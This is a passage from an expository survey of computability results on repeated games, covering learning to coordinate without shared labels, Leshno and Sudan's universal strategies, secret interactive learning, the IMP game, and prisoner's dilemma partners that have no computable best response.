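If M is total, a program can write N from M's code, using as q the blind player that always plays the opposite of M's move against the sequence so far. But no program can do this for every player, including the partial ones. Suppose some program took the code of any player and returned the code of one that learned strictly more blind partners. By the recursion theorem, we could write a player E that obtains its own code, passes it to this program, and then plays as the returned player would. E and the returned player would make the same moves and so learn the same partners, which contradicts the assumption that the returned player learns strictly more.

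This doesn't refute the method for total players. If we build E with that method, E's first move is defined as the opposite of E's first move, so the program calls itself forever and E is partial. E learns nobody, and is easy to improve on by hand, for instance with a player that always chooses Early.

### Why only blind players are forgiving

Osherson and Montagna call a total player p "forgiving" if finitely many mistakes never prevent a partner from coordinating with p. More exactly, if a player q learns p, then so does every player whose replies differ from q's after only finitely many series of p's moves. They proved that the forgiving players are exactly the blind ones.

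A blind player p is forgiving. It makes the same moves however its partner plays, so q and the altered version of q see the same series of moves. Once this series is longer than every series after which their replies differ, they play identically. So if q matches p from some round on, the altered version does too.

Conversely, suppose p is not blind. Then there is a first round in which p's move depends on what its partner has done. Two openings, s and t, lead p to different moves in that round but the same moves before it. Let q open with s. If p then makes its response to s, q computes p's move in each later round and matches it. If p makes its response to t, q plays the opposite of p's move forever. So q learns p. But changing finitely many of q's replies so that it opens with t gives a player that never matches p again after p responds to t, so p is not forgiving.

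The copier shows how far this meaning is from the everyday one. Suppose a copier that opens with Early has a partner who plans to come Early on the first two days. If the copier comes Early on the second day, the partner comes Early from then on; otherwise, the partner switches times every day. Without mistakes, they meet every day. But if the partner comes Late on the first day by mistake, the copier comes Late on the second day, the partner starts switching, and the two never meet.

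The copier is fairly forgiving in the everyday sense, since it meets anyone who makes a mistake and then keeps to one time. Here the partner's program turns one mistake into a permanent failure, which it can do only because the copier's next move shows that the mistake happened. The program could not do this with a blind player, whose moves never show what its partner has done.

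## Two strangers without agreed roles or labels

Two copiers with different opening moves never meet, because each keeps adjusting to the other. If one kept to a fixed time, the other could adjust to it, but they would first have to agree on who does which. Leshno and Sudan studied what two players can achieve without such an agreement in *Universal Communication via Robust Coordination* (2013).

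They were interested in communication. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob are on a game show. In each round a prize is behind the left or the right curtain. Alice sees where it is, but she can only choose the order in which Bob sees two pictures. Bob then picks a curtain. They win if both attach the same meaning to the order. There are two possible codes, so choosing a code is a coordination game with two moves. The pictures change every round, so after winning once they still don't know how to read the next pair. In another example, two business travellers are often sent to the same city and would like to have dinner together there. Every city has two equally good restaurants.

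### Partners that can still be brought to match

A player's knowledge set contains every strategy its partner might be using. A strategy is universal for a knowledge set if, with probability 1, it has only finitely many mismatches with each partner in the set. Between deterministic players, this is the same as matching from some round on, so a set of total players is learnable exactly when it has a computable universal strategy. Leshno and Sudan also considered universal strategies that no program can carry out.

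No strategy can learn to coordinate with every partner. For example, no player can settle into matching a partner who chooses by tossing a coin every day. Two players who both choose this way are in equilibrium, since neither can do better against a random partner. Results about reaching equilibrium, such as those that assume a "grain of truth" in the players' beliefs, therefore do not guarantee coordination.

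A less obvious case is a partner with a ten-bit password, a series of ten moves. If the other player makes these moves in the first ten rounds, the partner chooses Early forever. Otherwise, it tosses a coin every round. A player who knows the password can match this partner. But no strategy is universal for two such partners with different passwords, because the first ten moves can fit only one password.

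To exclude such cases, Leshno and Sudan required each partner to be coordinateable, meaning that after any history that can arise with the partner, some strategy would still come to match it. The partner above fails this test once it has received a wrong password. A deterministic partner always passes, because after any history some strategy makes the same moves as the partner from then on. The condition therefore excludes only partners that randomize.

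Even if every partner in a set is coordinateable, there may be no deterministic strategy that is universal for the set. Suppose a partner has an endless series of ten-bit passwords and plays the first one in the first ten rounds. If the other player plays the same ten bits in those rounds, the partner settles on Early. Otherwise it moves on to the next password. This partner is coordinateable, since a player who knows the next password can always get it to settle on Early. But for any deterministic learner, we can choose a series in which every password differs from what the learner plays in those ten rounds, so no deterministic strategy is universal for the set of all these partners.

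A learner that guesses at random does better. Each guess is right with probability 1/1024, so the learner eventually succeeds with probability 1, after an average of 1024 passwords, or 10,240 rounds. Now let the passwords get longer, with 10 bits, then 20, then 30 and so on. The probability that a random guesser ever succeeds is at most

1/2¹⁰ + 1/2²⁰ + 1/2³⁰ + … = 1/1023.

Almost all of this comes from the first password, so a guesser that misses it will probably never succeed. If the passwords are drawn at random, earlier ones give no clue to later ones, so any learner, however clever, has at most a 1/1023 chance on average. Therefore, for every learner, there is at least one series of passwords against which its chance is at most 1/1023.

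The difficulty is that there are too many partners to list, since no list, computable or not, contains every infinite series of passwords. Leshno and Sudan therefore also require the knowledge set to be countable, meaning that we can number its members 0, 1, 2 and so on. Any set of computable players is countable because we can number all programs. Such a set may include partners with ever-longer passwords, provided a program generates them. Random guessing still fails against these partners, but a learner can guess the program instead of the password, and the right program gives it every later password.

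### One player learns and the other does not

Leshno and Sudan proved that every countable set of deterministic coordinateable strategies has a deterministic universal strategy.

Let S₀, S₁, S₂, … be the strategies in the set. The universal strategy U works in stages. In stage j, it guesses that its partner is Sⱼ and plays a strategy that, starting from that point, would eventually match Sⱼ. It goes to the next stage once it has seen more mismatches than a correct guess would allow. With deterministic partners, U can play Sⱼ's own moves and go to the next stage after a single mismatch. U is then the elimination learner described earlier, which makes at most k mismatches with S_k.

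The list of players only has to exist here, whereas earlier a program had to produce it. No program can list the total players, but they are countable, so there is a universal strategy for all of them. To carry it out, a player would need to know which programs are total.

Leshno and Sudan note that the proof can be derived from Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*. In that theory, a "user" needs help from a "server" but doesn't know how to address it, like a computer that must print a page without knowing the printer's format. A server is helpful if some user could reach the goal with it. If the user can sense whether it is making progress, it can try one format after another and drop those that fail. Sensing is easy in the coordination game because both players see in every round whether they matched.

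This kind of search can be very slow. Suppose a user cannot reach the goal without help, and a helpful server ignores every message that does not begin with its password. Goldreich and colleagues proved that, for any user and any length ℓ, some ℓ-bit password causes the user to make at least 2^((ℓ−3)/2) errors, which is more than a million for 43 bits. Juba, in *Compatibility among Diversity*, argues that a user can do better only by knowing something about the servers. He describes earlier work with Sudan that relies on shared expectations, a weak form of prior agreement. In that work, a server's designer has a certain population of users in mind, and most of them reach their goal quickly. A new user who draws strategies at random from a similar population does roughly as well as a typical member, apart from moderately large constants and a penalty for the difference between the populations.

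### The learner's mirror image

U can match every total computable player but is not itself a total computable player. For both players to use the same strategy, that strategy must belong to the knowledge set for which it is universal. Goldreich and colleagues left a version of this problem open, asking which classes of strategies allow each side to have a universal strategy that also helps the other.

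A knowledge set trivially contains a player that is universal for it if its only member is the player who always chooses Early. But the two players then match from the first day, so they must have agreed on Early beforehand.

To exclude this, Leshno and Sudan required the knowledge set to be label-neutral, meaning that it contains the label-swapped copy of each of its members. The label-swapped copy S̄ of a strategy S treats Early as S treats Late, and vice versa. After a history h, S̄ makes the opposite of the move S would make after h̄, where h̄ is h with Early and Late exchanged throughout.

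A deterministic strategy S never matches its label-swapped copy S̄. Their first moves are opposite by definition. If they have mismatched in every round so far, the two moves in each round of S̄'s record are opposite, so exchanging Early and Late has the same effect as exchanging the players and produces S's own record. S̄ therefore works out the move that S is about to make and plays the other one.

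Therefore, no deterministic universal strategy for a label-neutral set belongs to that set. If it did, its label-swapped copy would belong too, and the two would never match.

Against S, the label-swapped copy makes the same moves as the contrarian for S, but it arises much more naturally, because the same programmer might have written it after listing the two options in the other order. For example, the majority-vote learner described earlier plays Early when the vote is tied, while its label-swapped copy plays Late. Because of that one difference, the two never choose the same option when they play each other, though each can learn all eight players with a one-move memory.

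The total computable players form a label-neutral set, since swapping two names in a program produces another program. This gives a second proof, one that doesn't use contrarians, that no computable deterministic strategy is universal for all of them. Leshno and Sudan point out that the same argument applies to any natural class defined by a limit on computing resources.

### Tossing a coin for the roles

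Leshno and Sudan describe the one-sided case as an active learner paired with a passive partner. The simplest active learner copies its partner, and the simplest passive partner always chooses the same time.

| | Partner keeps to one time | Partner copies |
|---|---|---|
| Player keeps to one time | They meet only if they chose the same time | They meet from the second day on |
| Player copies | They meet from the second day on | They meet only if they opened alike |

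Deciding who takes which role is a coordination problem, but the players can solve it with private coins. Suppose each tosses one coin to choose a role and another to choose an opening move. They succeed if they take different roles, which happens with probability 1/2. If they take the same role, they still succeed when their opening moves match, which happens half the time. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 3/4. When it fails, they mismatch every day, so both can toss again after two mismatches in a row. They do this on the same day because both see the same record. On average they mismatch once before they settle.

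This strategy also matches either copier and any partner who always keeps to one time. Swapping Early and Late doesn't change the strategy, because its coin flips are equally likely to pick either. It therefore belongs to a label-neutral set for which it is universal, which no deterministic strategy can do.

Leshno and Sudan proved that this works in general. We can enlarge any countable set of coordinateable strategies, including ones that toss coins, by adding a randomised strategy U and label-swapped copies of U and the original strategies, so that U is universal for the enlarged set. U again works in stages, using a list in which every original strategy appears infinitely often, and makes a random choice at the start of each stage.

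- With probability 1/2, it is active. It guesses that its partner is Sⱼ and plays a strategy that would match Sⱼ with probability at least 1/2 after a certain number of mismatches. If there are more, it starts a new stage.
- With probability 1/4, it keeps to Early, and with probability 1/4, it keeps to Late. It starts a new stage only after twice as many mismatches as any active attempt so far could have needed.

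If the partner is in the original set, U has infinitely many chances to guess it correctly. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/2, so U eventually matches the partner with probability 1.

If the partner is also playing U, the long passive stages can help the two players coordinate. Suppose one player starts a stage while the other is still in an earlier one. With probability 1/4, the first player keeps to Early for long enough to outlast the other's current stage. The other then has to start a new stage, and with probability 1/4 it also keeps to Early. From then on they never mismatch, so neither starts another stage. Each such opportunity therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/16, and the probability that a hundred in a row fail is less than 0.2 per cent.

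### When a program can do this

A program can carry out this version of U only if it can compute the strategies on the list, the strategies that match them, and the number of mismatches to allow in each stage. Because these requirements are demanding, Leshno and Sudan also give a version for partners that satisfy a stronger condition. A partner is uniformly coordinateable if one strategy can get it to match from any state its program might be in, and if the number of mismatches has a limit for each desired probability of success. A partner that requires ever-longer passwords can fail this condition, because a player who joins in the middle does not know which password is due.

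The second version of U uses the same probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but pauses after every c mismatches, for some fixed c. If it was passive, it starts a new stage. If it was active, it tosses a coin to decide whether to start a new stage or continue. This works without knowing in advance how long a correct guess would take to succeed, because the coin tosses have some chance of letting U continue for that long. A program can carry out this strategy whenever it can list the matching strategies and run them.

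The eight players that remember only one move are a simple example. Three strategies are enough to match all eight: always choosing Early, always choosing Late, and alternating between the two, which works with the reversers. With the right partner, each strategy mismatches at most once. U can try the three in turn, so it is a short program with a source of random bits.

If both players use this version from the start, they count the same mismatches, so they pause in the same rounds. At each pause, both start a new stage with probability at least 1/4. If they do, both keep to the same time with probability 1/8. Each pause therefore leads to permanent matching with probability at least 1/32, and the players have at most 32c mismatches on average. This limit doesn't depend on how many other partners they are prepared to meet.

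*On Learning to Coordinate* showed that a few random bits help a program learn fixed sets of partners. Private coin tosses solve the problem of two learners who are mirror images of each other, but no number of tosses lets a program learn every total partner. Suppose a program tosses finitely many coins before each move. A partner can check every coin result consistent with the play so far, work out which move the program is more likely to make, and play the other. The two then match with probability at most 1/2 in each round, whatever happened before, so the probability that they ever settle into matching every round is zero.

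### How fast players can meet without common labels

Leshno and Sudan ask only whether the players eventually match. Earlier, in *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) studied how two players with identical preferences can best play when neither knows which of several equally good equilibria the other will choose. According to Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, Haller and Crawford require each player to treat indistinguishable moves alike, and players in indistinguishable positions to use the same strategy.

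*Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2008) gives a reason for this. Imagine that each player hires a consultant, who writes the game as a table and labels the options A, B, C and D. The other player's consultant may list them in a different order, so advising A would be arbitrary. If the options differ only in these labels, the consultant can do no better than recommend each with probability 1/4. The players can do better if one option stands out. Suppose they receive $12 each for matching on any of three options and x dollars each for matching on the fourth. If they choose at random among the three, they earn $4 each on average. Both can identify the fourth option, so they do better by choosing it if x is more than 4.

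In a repeated game, the first round can create such differences. If there are three options and the players choose different ones, exactly one option remains that neither chose, so both can choose it in the second round and be certain to meet. With two options, the players' positions are still symmetric after a miss, so the best they can do is toss a coin each round until they match. This takes two rounds on average, but no number of rounds guarantees a match.

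*The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) gives the best possible coordination times for any number of options.

| Options | Best average number of rounds | Fewest rounds that guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No guarantee possible |
| 3 | 1⅔ | 2 |
| 4 | 2½ | No guarantee possible |
| 5 | 2⅓ | 3 |
| 6 | 2⅔ | No guarantee possible |
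| 7 | 2 5/7 | 4 |

When the number of options is even, the players cannot guarantee a match. They can still match quickly on average. If they miss in the first round, each player then chooses at random between its own first choice and its partner's, so they match with probability 1/2 in each later round. With m options, this takes 3 − 2/m rounds on average, which is below three even with a thousand options. The players can do better only when there are three or five options.

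These times are much shorter than a search through a list of possible partners would take, because both players are assumed to reason in the same way. Goyal and Janssen object that this assumption already contains a convention. Once two players have met at Early, they can keep meeting if both repeat that choice or if both alternate between Early and Late. If one repeats and the other alternates, they miss each other the next day. Neither plan is better, so the players cannot settle on one by rationality alone.

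Kuusisto and Rönnholm agree that players need a convention if several methods are equally good. But in their version the game ends at the first match, and they prove that the method with the best average is unique unless there are four options. Leshno and Sudan's universal strategies deal with the objection differently. If one player repeats and the other alternates, that is just another mismatch, and a learner with both plans on its list will eventually try the right one.

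### What the strangers still share

To meet more often than chance, the two travellers need some description of the restaurants that they both use, such as "the more northerly one", even if they have not agreed to go there. Leshno and Sudan observe that meeting at a restaurant in Denver does not tell the travellers which one to choose in Salt Lake City. But their proofs use the same two names for the moves in every round, and label neutrality allows only for swapping these names in all rounds at once. If each traveller instead privately numbered the restaurants at random in every new city, nothing they had learned in earlier cities would help, and they would meet half the time whatever they did.

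Goyal and Janssen describe a milder case, adapted from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. One player calls the two moves Top and Bottom. The other calls them Tottom and Bop, where Tottom means Top until a certain date and Bottom after it. If each sticks to what it calls the same move, their moves stop matching on that date, and each may accuse the other of having switched. A learner can handle this if its list of possible partners includes ones who switch on that date, but two players who rely on repeating one move cannot.

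Leshno and Sudan also give both players the same knowledge set. Two designers who have never met would probably write different lists. Their programs can still meet each other if both use the version of U that pauses after a fixed number of mismatches. The program that goes longer between pauses begins keeping to Early with probability at least 1/8 each time it pauses. The other program pauses at the same moment or before the first one gives up, and it also begins keeping to Early with probability at least 1/8. The two therefore settle with probability 1, even if their lists have no partner in common. The lists still matter with other kinds of partners, since a program may never match one that is missing from its list.

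The proofs don't depend on the partner's motives, so U matches any partner in its set, even one who would prefer to avoid it. Shared interests still matter, because a partner who wants to avoid U has reason to choose a strategy outside the set. In the prisoner's dilemma, labels cause no difficulty because players can tell from the payoffs which move is cooperation. But matching doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two players who defect in every round also match. If the goal is instead to cooperate, even a deterministic partner may not be coordinateable. GRIM, for example, never cooperates again after a single defection.

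Finally, the players must see each other's moves without error. Suppose each misreads one move in a thousand, and both use the version of U with c = 1. Even after they have settled, about once every 500 rounds one of them will see a mismatch that did not happen. That player then starts a new stage and may change its behaviour, and the other cannot tell why. A larger c delays this but does not prevent it, so the two never settle permanently.

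Small errors in what players know about the payoffs can stop them from coordinating, even in a single round. In *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, a forum post with proofs, two players each earn 1 if both choose X, and u if both choose Y. Each player sees u with its own small error. If each chooses Y whenever its reading is above 1, they will often choose differently when u is close to 1. No other rule solves this if the players choose independently after seeing their readings. For some value of u between 0 and 2, they earn at least 1/2 less on average than the best possible payoff. This is because the errors make each player's probability of choosing Y change gradually as u rises. Either a player chooses badly at least half the time at one end of the range, or its probability passes through 1/2 somewhere in between, where the two players match only half the time.

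If both players also see the same random number and use it to set a common threshold for choosing Y, they can come as close as they like to the best payoff when errors are small enough. Private coins cannot replace this number in a single round, but they work for Leshno and Sudan's players because the game continues, so each player can see how the other's coins fell and try again.

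## Predicting a partner, finding its program, and learning it unnoticed

To match a partner, a player only has to predict the partner's next move correctly. Finding the partner's program is harder, and researchers usually study that task using identification in the limit, a definition E. Mark Gold published in 1967. A learner sees the values of an unknown function one at a time and names a program after each one. It identifies the function if, from some point on, it always names the same program and that program computes the function. The learner never has to know that it has reached its final answer.

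No learner identifies every total computable function. This follows from the non-union theorem, and *Limits of Computational Learning* (Kötzing, 2012) also gives a short direct proof. Suppose some learner could identify them all. After any finite series of values, the function could continue with 0s forever or with 1s forever. These are different functions, so at least one of them must eventually make the learner change its guess. A program can search for a run of 0s or 1s that causes a change, add it to the series, and repeat. This produces a computable function on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so the learner doesn't identify it.

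Papazov and Flammarion (2025) showed that information about running times can remove this limit. In the simplest case, each value comes with an upper bound on the time that some correct program needs to compute it. The learner can then name the first program that has produced every value so far within its time bound. An incorrect program eventually gives a wrong value or exceeds a time bound. Without these bounds, the learner cannot tell a slow program from one that will never finish.

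### Why neither task includes the other

In a repeated game, the function to identify is the partner's strategy, which maps every possible history to a reply. Someone trying to identify the strategy sees the partner's reply to every history, while a player sees only the replies along the path the game takes. Osherson and Montagna proved that some sets of players can be matched but not identified, and others can be identified but not matched.

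For the first case, again let 0 stand for Early and 1 for Late, and consider the set of all total players that play 1 forever once their partner has opened with 1. The player who always chooses 1 matches all of them from the second round on. But after a partner opens with 0, members of the set can behave in any computable way, so identifying them all would mean identifying every total computable function.

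A set with the opposite property contains players that reveal their own program, but only to a partner whose first move matches theirs. To reveal its program, number e, such a player plays e 1s and then a 0, like the self-describing blind players discussed earlier. Someone who can see its replies to every history can identify e with one guess, by looking at its first move and then at its replies to a partner who opens with the same move.

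A player has to choose its first move before it sees its partner's. Suppose M opens with 0. The set contains a player that opens with 1 and would reveal its program to a partner who also opened with 1. After M opens with 0, this player computes M's next move in every round and plays the opposite, so M never matches it. M cannot try the other opening because the game never restarts. If M is partial, a suitable total partner still exists, for the same reason as with the partial targets discussed earlier. A player that tosses a coin for its opening has a 1/2 chance of reading the program, after which it can match this partner forever.

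Kötzing sorts such problems by what the learner has to produce and by whether the other side reacts.

| | The other side ignores the learner | The other side reacts |
|---|---|---|
| The learner names a program | Identification | Dynamic modelling |
| The learner predicts the next value | Extrapolation | Coordination |

When the partner does not react to the learner, predicting it and finding its program are closely related. A learner that finds correct programs can run them to predict the next value, and a learner that predicts well can name the program that continues the record with the learner's predictions. Kötzing proves that the same sets can be learned either way, as long as the learner may keep switching between correct programs.

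Some sets of functions become unlearnable if the learner must settle on one program. One such set contains the functions whose values, with finitely many exceptions, are all programs for the function itself. A learner that outputs the last value it saw is right from some point on, but it may keep changing programs forever. No learner can settle on a correct program for every function in this set. Letting a learner switch forever between finitely many correct programs does not make more sets learnable, because it could instead combine the guesses that the data have not yet contradicted into one program that runs them side by side and returns the first answer.

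### Players whose moves are guesses

In dynamic modelling, both players move in every round by naming a program as a guess about the other player, and each then sees which program the other named. A player learns its partner if, from some round on, every program it names computes the partner's whole sequence of moves in that game. The program does not have to give the partner's replies to histories that never occur.

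*Learning secrets interactively* (Case and Kötzing, 2012) studied this setting, and *Secretive interaction* (Skapinakis, 2024) extended that work. Skapinakis compares three standards for learning a partner. The weakest lets the learner name a different correct program in every round, a stricter one lets it switch between finitely many correct programs, and the strictest requires it to settle on one. A player learns secretly if it learns its partner and the partner does not learn it by the same standard.

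For any total player g, we can build a player that learns it. Let e be a program that simulates the game between g and a player who names e in every round, and returns g's move in any requested round. The recursion theorem lets e refer to its own number. The player who always names e has learned g from the start without looking at any of g's moves, because it was written with g's code built in. No single player learns every g, since the non-union theorem rules this out for blind players.

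But some players always learn anyone who learns them. For example, someone might begin every letter by quoting the last letter they received. To predict all of their letters, you would also have to predict your own. If you sent them your prediction, they could read your future letters in it.

A player g can do this with numbers. When its partner names program d, g replies by naming a program G(d), with a different reply for each d. G(d) predicts the partner's move in round x as follows.

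1. It runs d to get the partner's forecast of g's move in round x + 1.
2. It searches for the number c for which G(c) is that move.
3. It returns c, because g replies with G(c) only when its partner has just named c.

If d is correct about g, G(d) is correct about all of the partner's moves, past and future. So if a partner learns g, g learns that partner one round later. If d is wrong, G(d) may run forever, but g never gets stuck, because it writes these programs without running them. Skapinakis notes that g needs to remember only its partner's last move.

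This depends on the learner's guesses being public. In an ordinary repeated game, a player can model its partner without announcing the model, so the partner has no forecast to decode.

A player can learn less capable partners in secret. Case and Kötzing showed that some players learn infinitely many others without being learned back by any of them. For example, suppose each partner names the same program in every round, chosen from the infinitely many that print 0 forever. A learner can keep a list of such programs, recognise the number its partner repeats, and name a program that prints that number forever. The learner's guess is then correct, while the partner always predicts 0 and is wrong, provided the learner's own program has a number other than 0. Against anyone else, the learner names a program that never produces an answer, so it learns nobody who could learn it back.

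A single learner can learn every player whose first move is the number of its own program, because it can use that number to simulate that player. But Skapinakis proved that no learner can learn all of these players secretly, because one of them also uses the decoding method above.

### Partners that follow scientific rules

Skapinakis also asked whether a player that has to follow some rule of good scientific practice can still protect itself from being learned secretly. The secretive learners in these results contain their partner's code. The results therefore show that a rule leaves a player open to at least one opponent, but not that an opponent without the player's code could learn the player secretly.

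A consistent player names only programs that agree with all the moves it has seen so far. For every consistent player, there is a learner that learns it and keeps it from ever settling on finitely many programs. If the consistent player has made k different guesses so far, the learner writes k + 1 versions of a correct program for its partner, which differ only in irrelevant details but have different numbers. It then works out how its partner would respond to each. No guess can agree with two different latest moves, so the k + 1 versions would lead to k + 1 different guesses. At least one of these guesses is new, and the learner names the version that leads to it.

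The consistent player may still guess a correct program every time, but a new one in each round. Skapinakis gives an example of a consistent player that learns every player that learns it, if both may keep changing programs. It uses the decoding method for future moves and adds a list of past moves to each program, so its guesses always agree with what has been played.

Accountable players do worse. They name only programs that give a forecast for at least one round still to come, so their guesses can always be tested. For every accountable player, some learner learns it secretly by switching between two correct programs. Before moving, the learner works out its partner's current guess and runs it on all the remaining rounds in parallel until it gets a forecast for one of them. When that round comes, the learner names whichever of its two programs the guess did not forecast, then repeats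 this with the partner's next guess. The partner is therefore wrong infinitely often and fails by all three standards.

Here a learner benefits from having two correct programs for its partner, although switching between finitely many correct programs gives no advantage when the other side does not react. The two programs describe the partner identically, but they count as different moves, and the partner has to predict which one the learner will play next.

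A simple-minded player follows a version of Occam's razor. It may settle only on a program that is not much larger than the smallest correct one, with a fixed computable function setting the limit. Skapinakis argues that every simple-minded player can also be learned secretly by a learner that uses finitely many programs. The learner can use its own program to bound the size of any guess its partner could settle on. Only finitely many guesses fall below this bound, so the learner tries to make each one wrong in turn. The difficulty is that a guess may never give a forecast for the round in question, in which case the learner waits forever. For this case, the printed proof substitutes a learner that names one of the old programs forever. But that program simulates the original learner, which is stuck, so the argument seems to need another step.

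### More than two players

With more than two players, everyone sees everyone's moves, and each move names one program for each of the other players. Skapinakis proved that we can add any number of learners to any fixed group of players so that each learner learns the whole group and all the other learners. Each learner names the same programs in every round. As with two players, whoever writes the learners needs the original group's code.

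Learning a player unnoticed becomes harder when a third player can use what the learner reveals. Suppose g never makes the same move after two different records. Then g has a "protector", a player that learns anyone who learns g. Each of g's moves identifies the record that led to it, so a correct forecast of g's moves also contains those records, including the learner's own moves. The protector decodes them from the learner's guess about g, even if g doesn't try to learn anyone.

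The protector has to know which part of the learner's move is about g. Skapinakis suggests that a learner might avoid detection if it didn't have to list its guesses in a fixed order, or if several learners could communicate secretly and divide up the guesses.

### One player matches and the other escapes

Some partners try to avoid being matched, as in matching pennies, where two players each choose 0 or 1. The matcher wins the round if the choices are equal, and the evader wins if they differ. In *The IMP game*, Brand and Dowe (2016) studied a version in which programs play forever and each player's payoff is its long-run share of wins. The players see only who won each earlier round. The philosopher Michael Scriven had informally introduced a similar contest to argue that humans are innately unpredictable, and Lewis and Richardson later used it to argue against him.

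If both players can toss a new coin in every round, the game has an equilibrium in which each wins half the time. Brand and Dowe instead have each player choose a deterministic program at the start, possibly at random. If the programs must always produce a move, this version has no Nash equilibrium.

To see why, suppose the evader draws its program from some probability distribution, and number the total programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. For some number X, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the evader's program is among the first X. The matcher can have these X programs built in and work through them by elimination. With probability at least 0.99, it then loses fewer than X rounds and wins the rest. The same argument works for any probability below 1, so the matcher can get a payoff arbitrarily close to 1 against any fixed distribution. The evader can do the same against any fixed distribution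 for the matcher by playing the opposite of each move it predicts. An equilibrium would therefore have to give both players a payoff of 1, which is impossible because their payoffs always add up to 1.

Neither side therefore has an advantage in principle. Whichever side knows the other's distribution can win almost every time, much as a player in a contest to name the highest number can win by knowing the other's number and naming a higher one.

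The result changes if running forever counts as a move, so that a program plays 1 by stopping and 0 by never stopping. A single matcher program can then win all but finitely many rounds against every evader. It uses elimination on a list of all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. In each round, it runs the program that is its current guess and stops if and only if that program stops.

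An evader cannot use the same method, because it would have to stop exactly when the matcher's program runs forever. That requires knowing that the program will never stop, whereas copying the program does not. The diagonal argument therefore fails here, although it works for programs that always produce a move.

The advantage comes from the rule about what counts as a move. If running forever counts as 0 for the matcher but as 1 for the evader, the evader wins all but finitely many rounds. It runs the matcher's program and stops when that program stops, so the two moves are always different. This game could not be played as described, because a referee would have to know which programs will never stop. When programs must move within a time limit, there is no equilibrium.

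Under this second rule, the matcher can still do well against a blind evader, one whose sequence of moves does not depend on the game. Suppose the matcher wants to know the evader's moves in 1,023 future rounds, each of which depends on whether a particular program stops. It can make one of its own moves depend on whether at least 512 of these programs stop, by running all 1,023 and stopping once 512 have stopped. If it later learns whether that move was 1 or 0, it knows whether at least 512 stop. Ten such moves, each halving the range of possible totals, give the exact number that stop. The matcher can then run all 1,023 programs until that many have stopped, and it knows the rest never will.

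The matcher may lose the ten rounds it uses for questions, but they let it win 1,023 others, and its share of wins approaches 1 as the blocks get longer. Since it sees only wins and losses, it has to know a few of the evader's moves before it can work out its own moves. It can guess these by tossing coins and guess again after each failure. Brand and Dowe proved that a program with random bits can use this method to achieve a payoff of 1 against any such evader, with probability 1.

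## The prisoner's dilemma against a partner with no computable best response

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike the coordination game, a player that knows its partner's program may still be unable to earn the highest payoff. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, constructed a computable partner that has a best response under average payoffs, but no program plays one. Unlike a contrarian, which is written to defeat one particular player, this one partner defeats every program because its cooperation depends on questions that no program can always answer.

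### A partner that sets tests

The version below adapts a construction by Dargaj and Simonsen. We number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and hold test t in round 2^t. The player's move in that round counts as its answer to the question of what happens when program t runs with its own number, t, as input.

| What program t does | Correct move |
|---|---|
| Stops with output 0 | Cooperate |
| Stops with any other output | Defect |
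| Never stops | Either |

The partner begins by cooperating. In each round n, it runs every program tested so far for n steps. If one of them has stopped and the player's answer about it was wrong, the partner defects from then on. Otherwise it cooperates. Each run has a time limit, so the partner always produces a move and is a total player.

The best response is to answer every test correctly and defect in all other rounds. The partner then cooperates forever, and the player earns 5 in every round that is not a test. The long-run average is also 5, because tests are too rare to affect it (only 20 occur in the first million rounds).

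No program can make the correct move in every test. For any program L, we can write another program that takes a number t, simulates the game between L and the partner up to round 2^t, and outputs 1 if L cooperates in that round and 0 if L defects. This program has some number e. If L cooperates in test e, program e outputs 1 on its own number, so the correct move was to defect. If L defects, program e outputs 0, so the correct move was to cooperate. In both cases L makes the wrong move, the partner eventually detects it, and L's average payoff is then at most 1.

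Even if L contains the partner's code and a long table of correct answers, it will make a mistake after the table runs out. Coin tosses don't help. If a coin-tossing program had any chance of answering every test correctly, that chance would rise above 1/2 after some series of tosses. A deterministic program could then start from that series, work out which move the coin-tossing program is more likely to make in each test, and always be right.

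The loss of 4 a round is the largest possible, because a player never earns more than 5 and can always get at least 1 by defecting.

Dargaj and Simonsen's first printed construction needs a small correction for the prisoner's dilemma. It uses two moves as answers, one that can earn the highest payoff and one that is the best reply to the partner's most damaging move. In this game both are defection, so a player who always defects would pass every test. Their later construction avoids this by using any two different moves.

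Knoblauch also found a computable partner against which no strategy, computable or not, is a best response. In a simple example by Dargaj and Simonsen, the partner defects until the player first defects, in round t, and then defects only in rounds whose number is a multiple of t + 1. A player who defects from round t on averages (5t + 1)/(t + 1), which is 3 for t = 1, 4.6 for t = 9 and 4.96 for t = 99. Waiting longer to defect always raises the average, but a player who never defects averages 0. Programs can average as close to 5 as they like against this partner, so the lack of a best response is not due to the limits of computability.

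### Partners that give further chances

Once the testing partner has started to defect, a program that defects too is playing a best response from that point on. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, therefore asked whether a program can at least be eventually optimal, meaning that after some number of rounds, no strategy that made the same moves up to then would earn more.

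They proved that even this can be impossible. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, T is 4 instead of 5. They constructed a partner against which the best response averages 4, but no program averages more than 2.5 against it, and none eventually plays even approximately optimally.

Phase m of the game lasts 2^m rounds, about as many as all the earlier phases together. Each number m encodes three numbers i, j and k, and there is one test round for each i and j. If program i, given the same record the player had in that round, takes exactly k steps to produce the move the player made, the partner defects throughout phase m. Otherwise it cooperates throughout.

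If the player is program i, it makes program i's move in every test round, so for each j there is a phase in which it earns at most 1 a round. By the end of that phase, its average is at most (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The best response avoids all punishment by making the opposite of program i's move in each of program i's test rounds. If program i would never produce a move, the player can defect, but no program can always tell whether program i would produce one.

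This partner needs very little computing time. In the first million rounds, it never has to simulate more than about 20 steps of any program. Limiting the partner to polynomial time therefore does not guarantee a computable best response, or even a nearly best one.

The figure of 2.5 depends on defining the average payoff as the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning. With the usual ways of encoding three numbers as one, the partner punishes in a shrinking share of the phases, so the running average of a player who always defects repeatedly climbs back close to 4.

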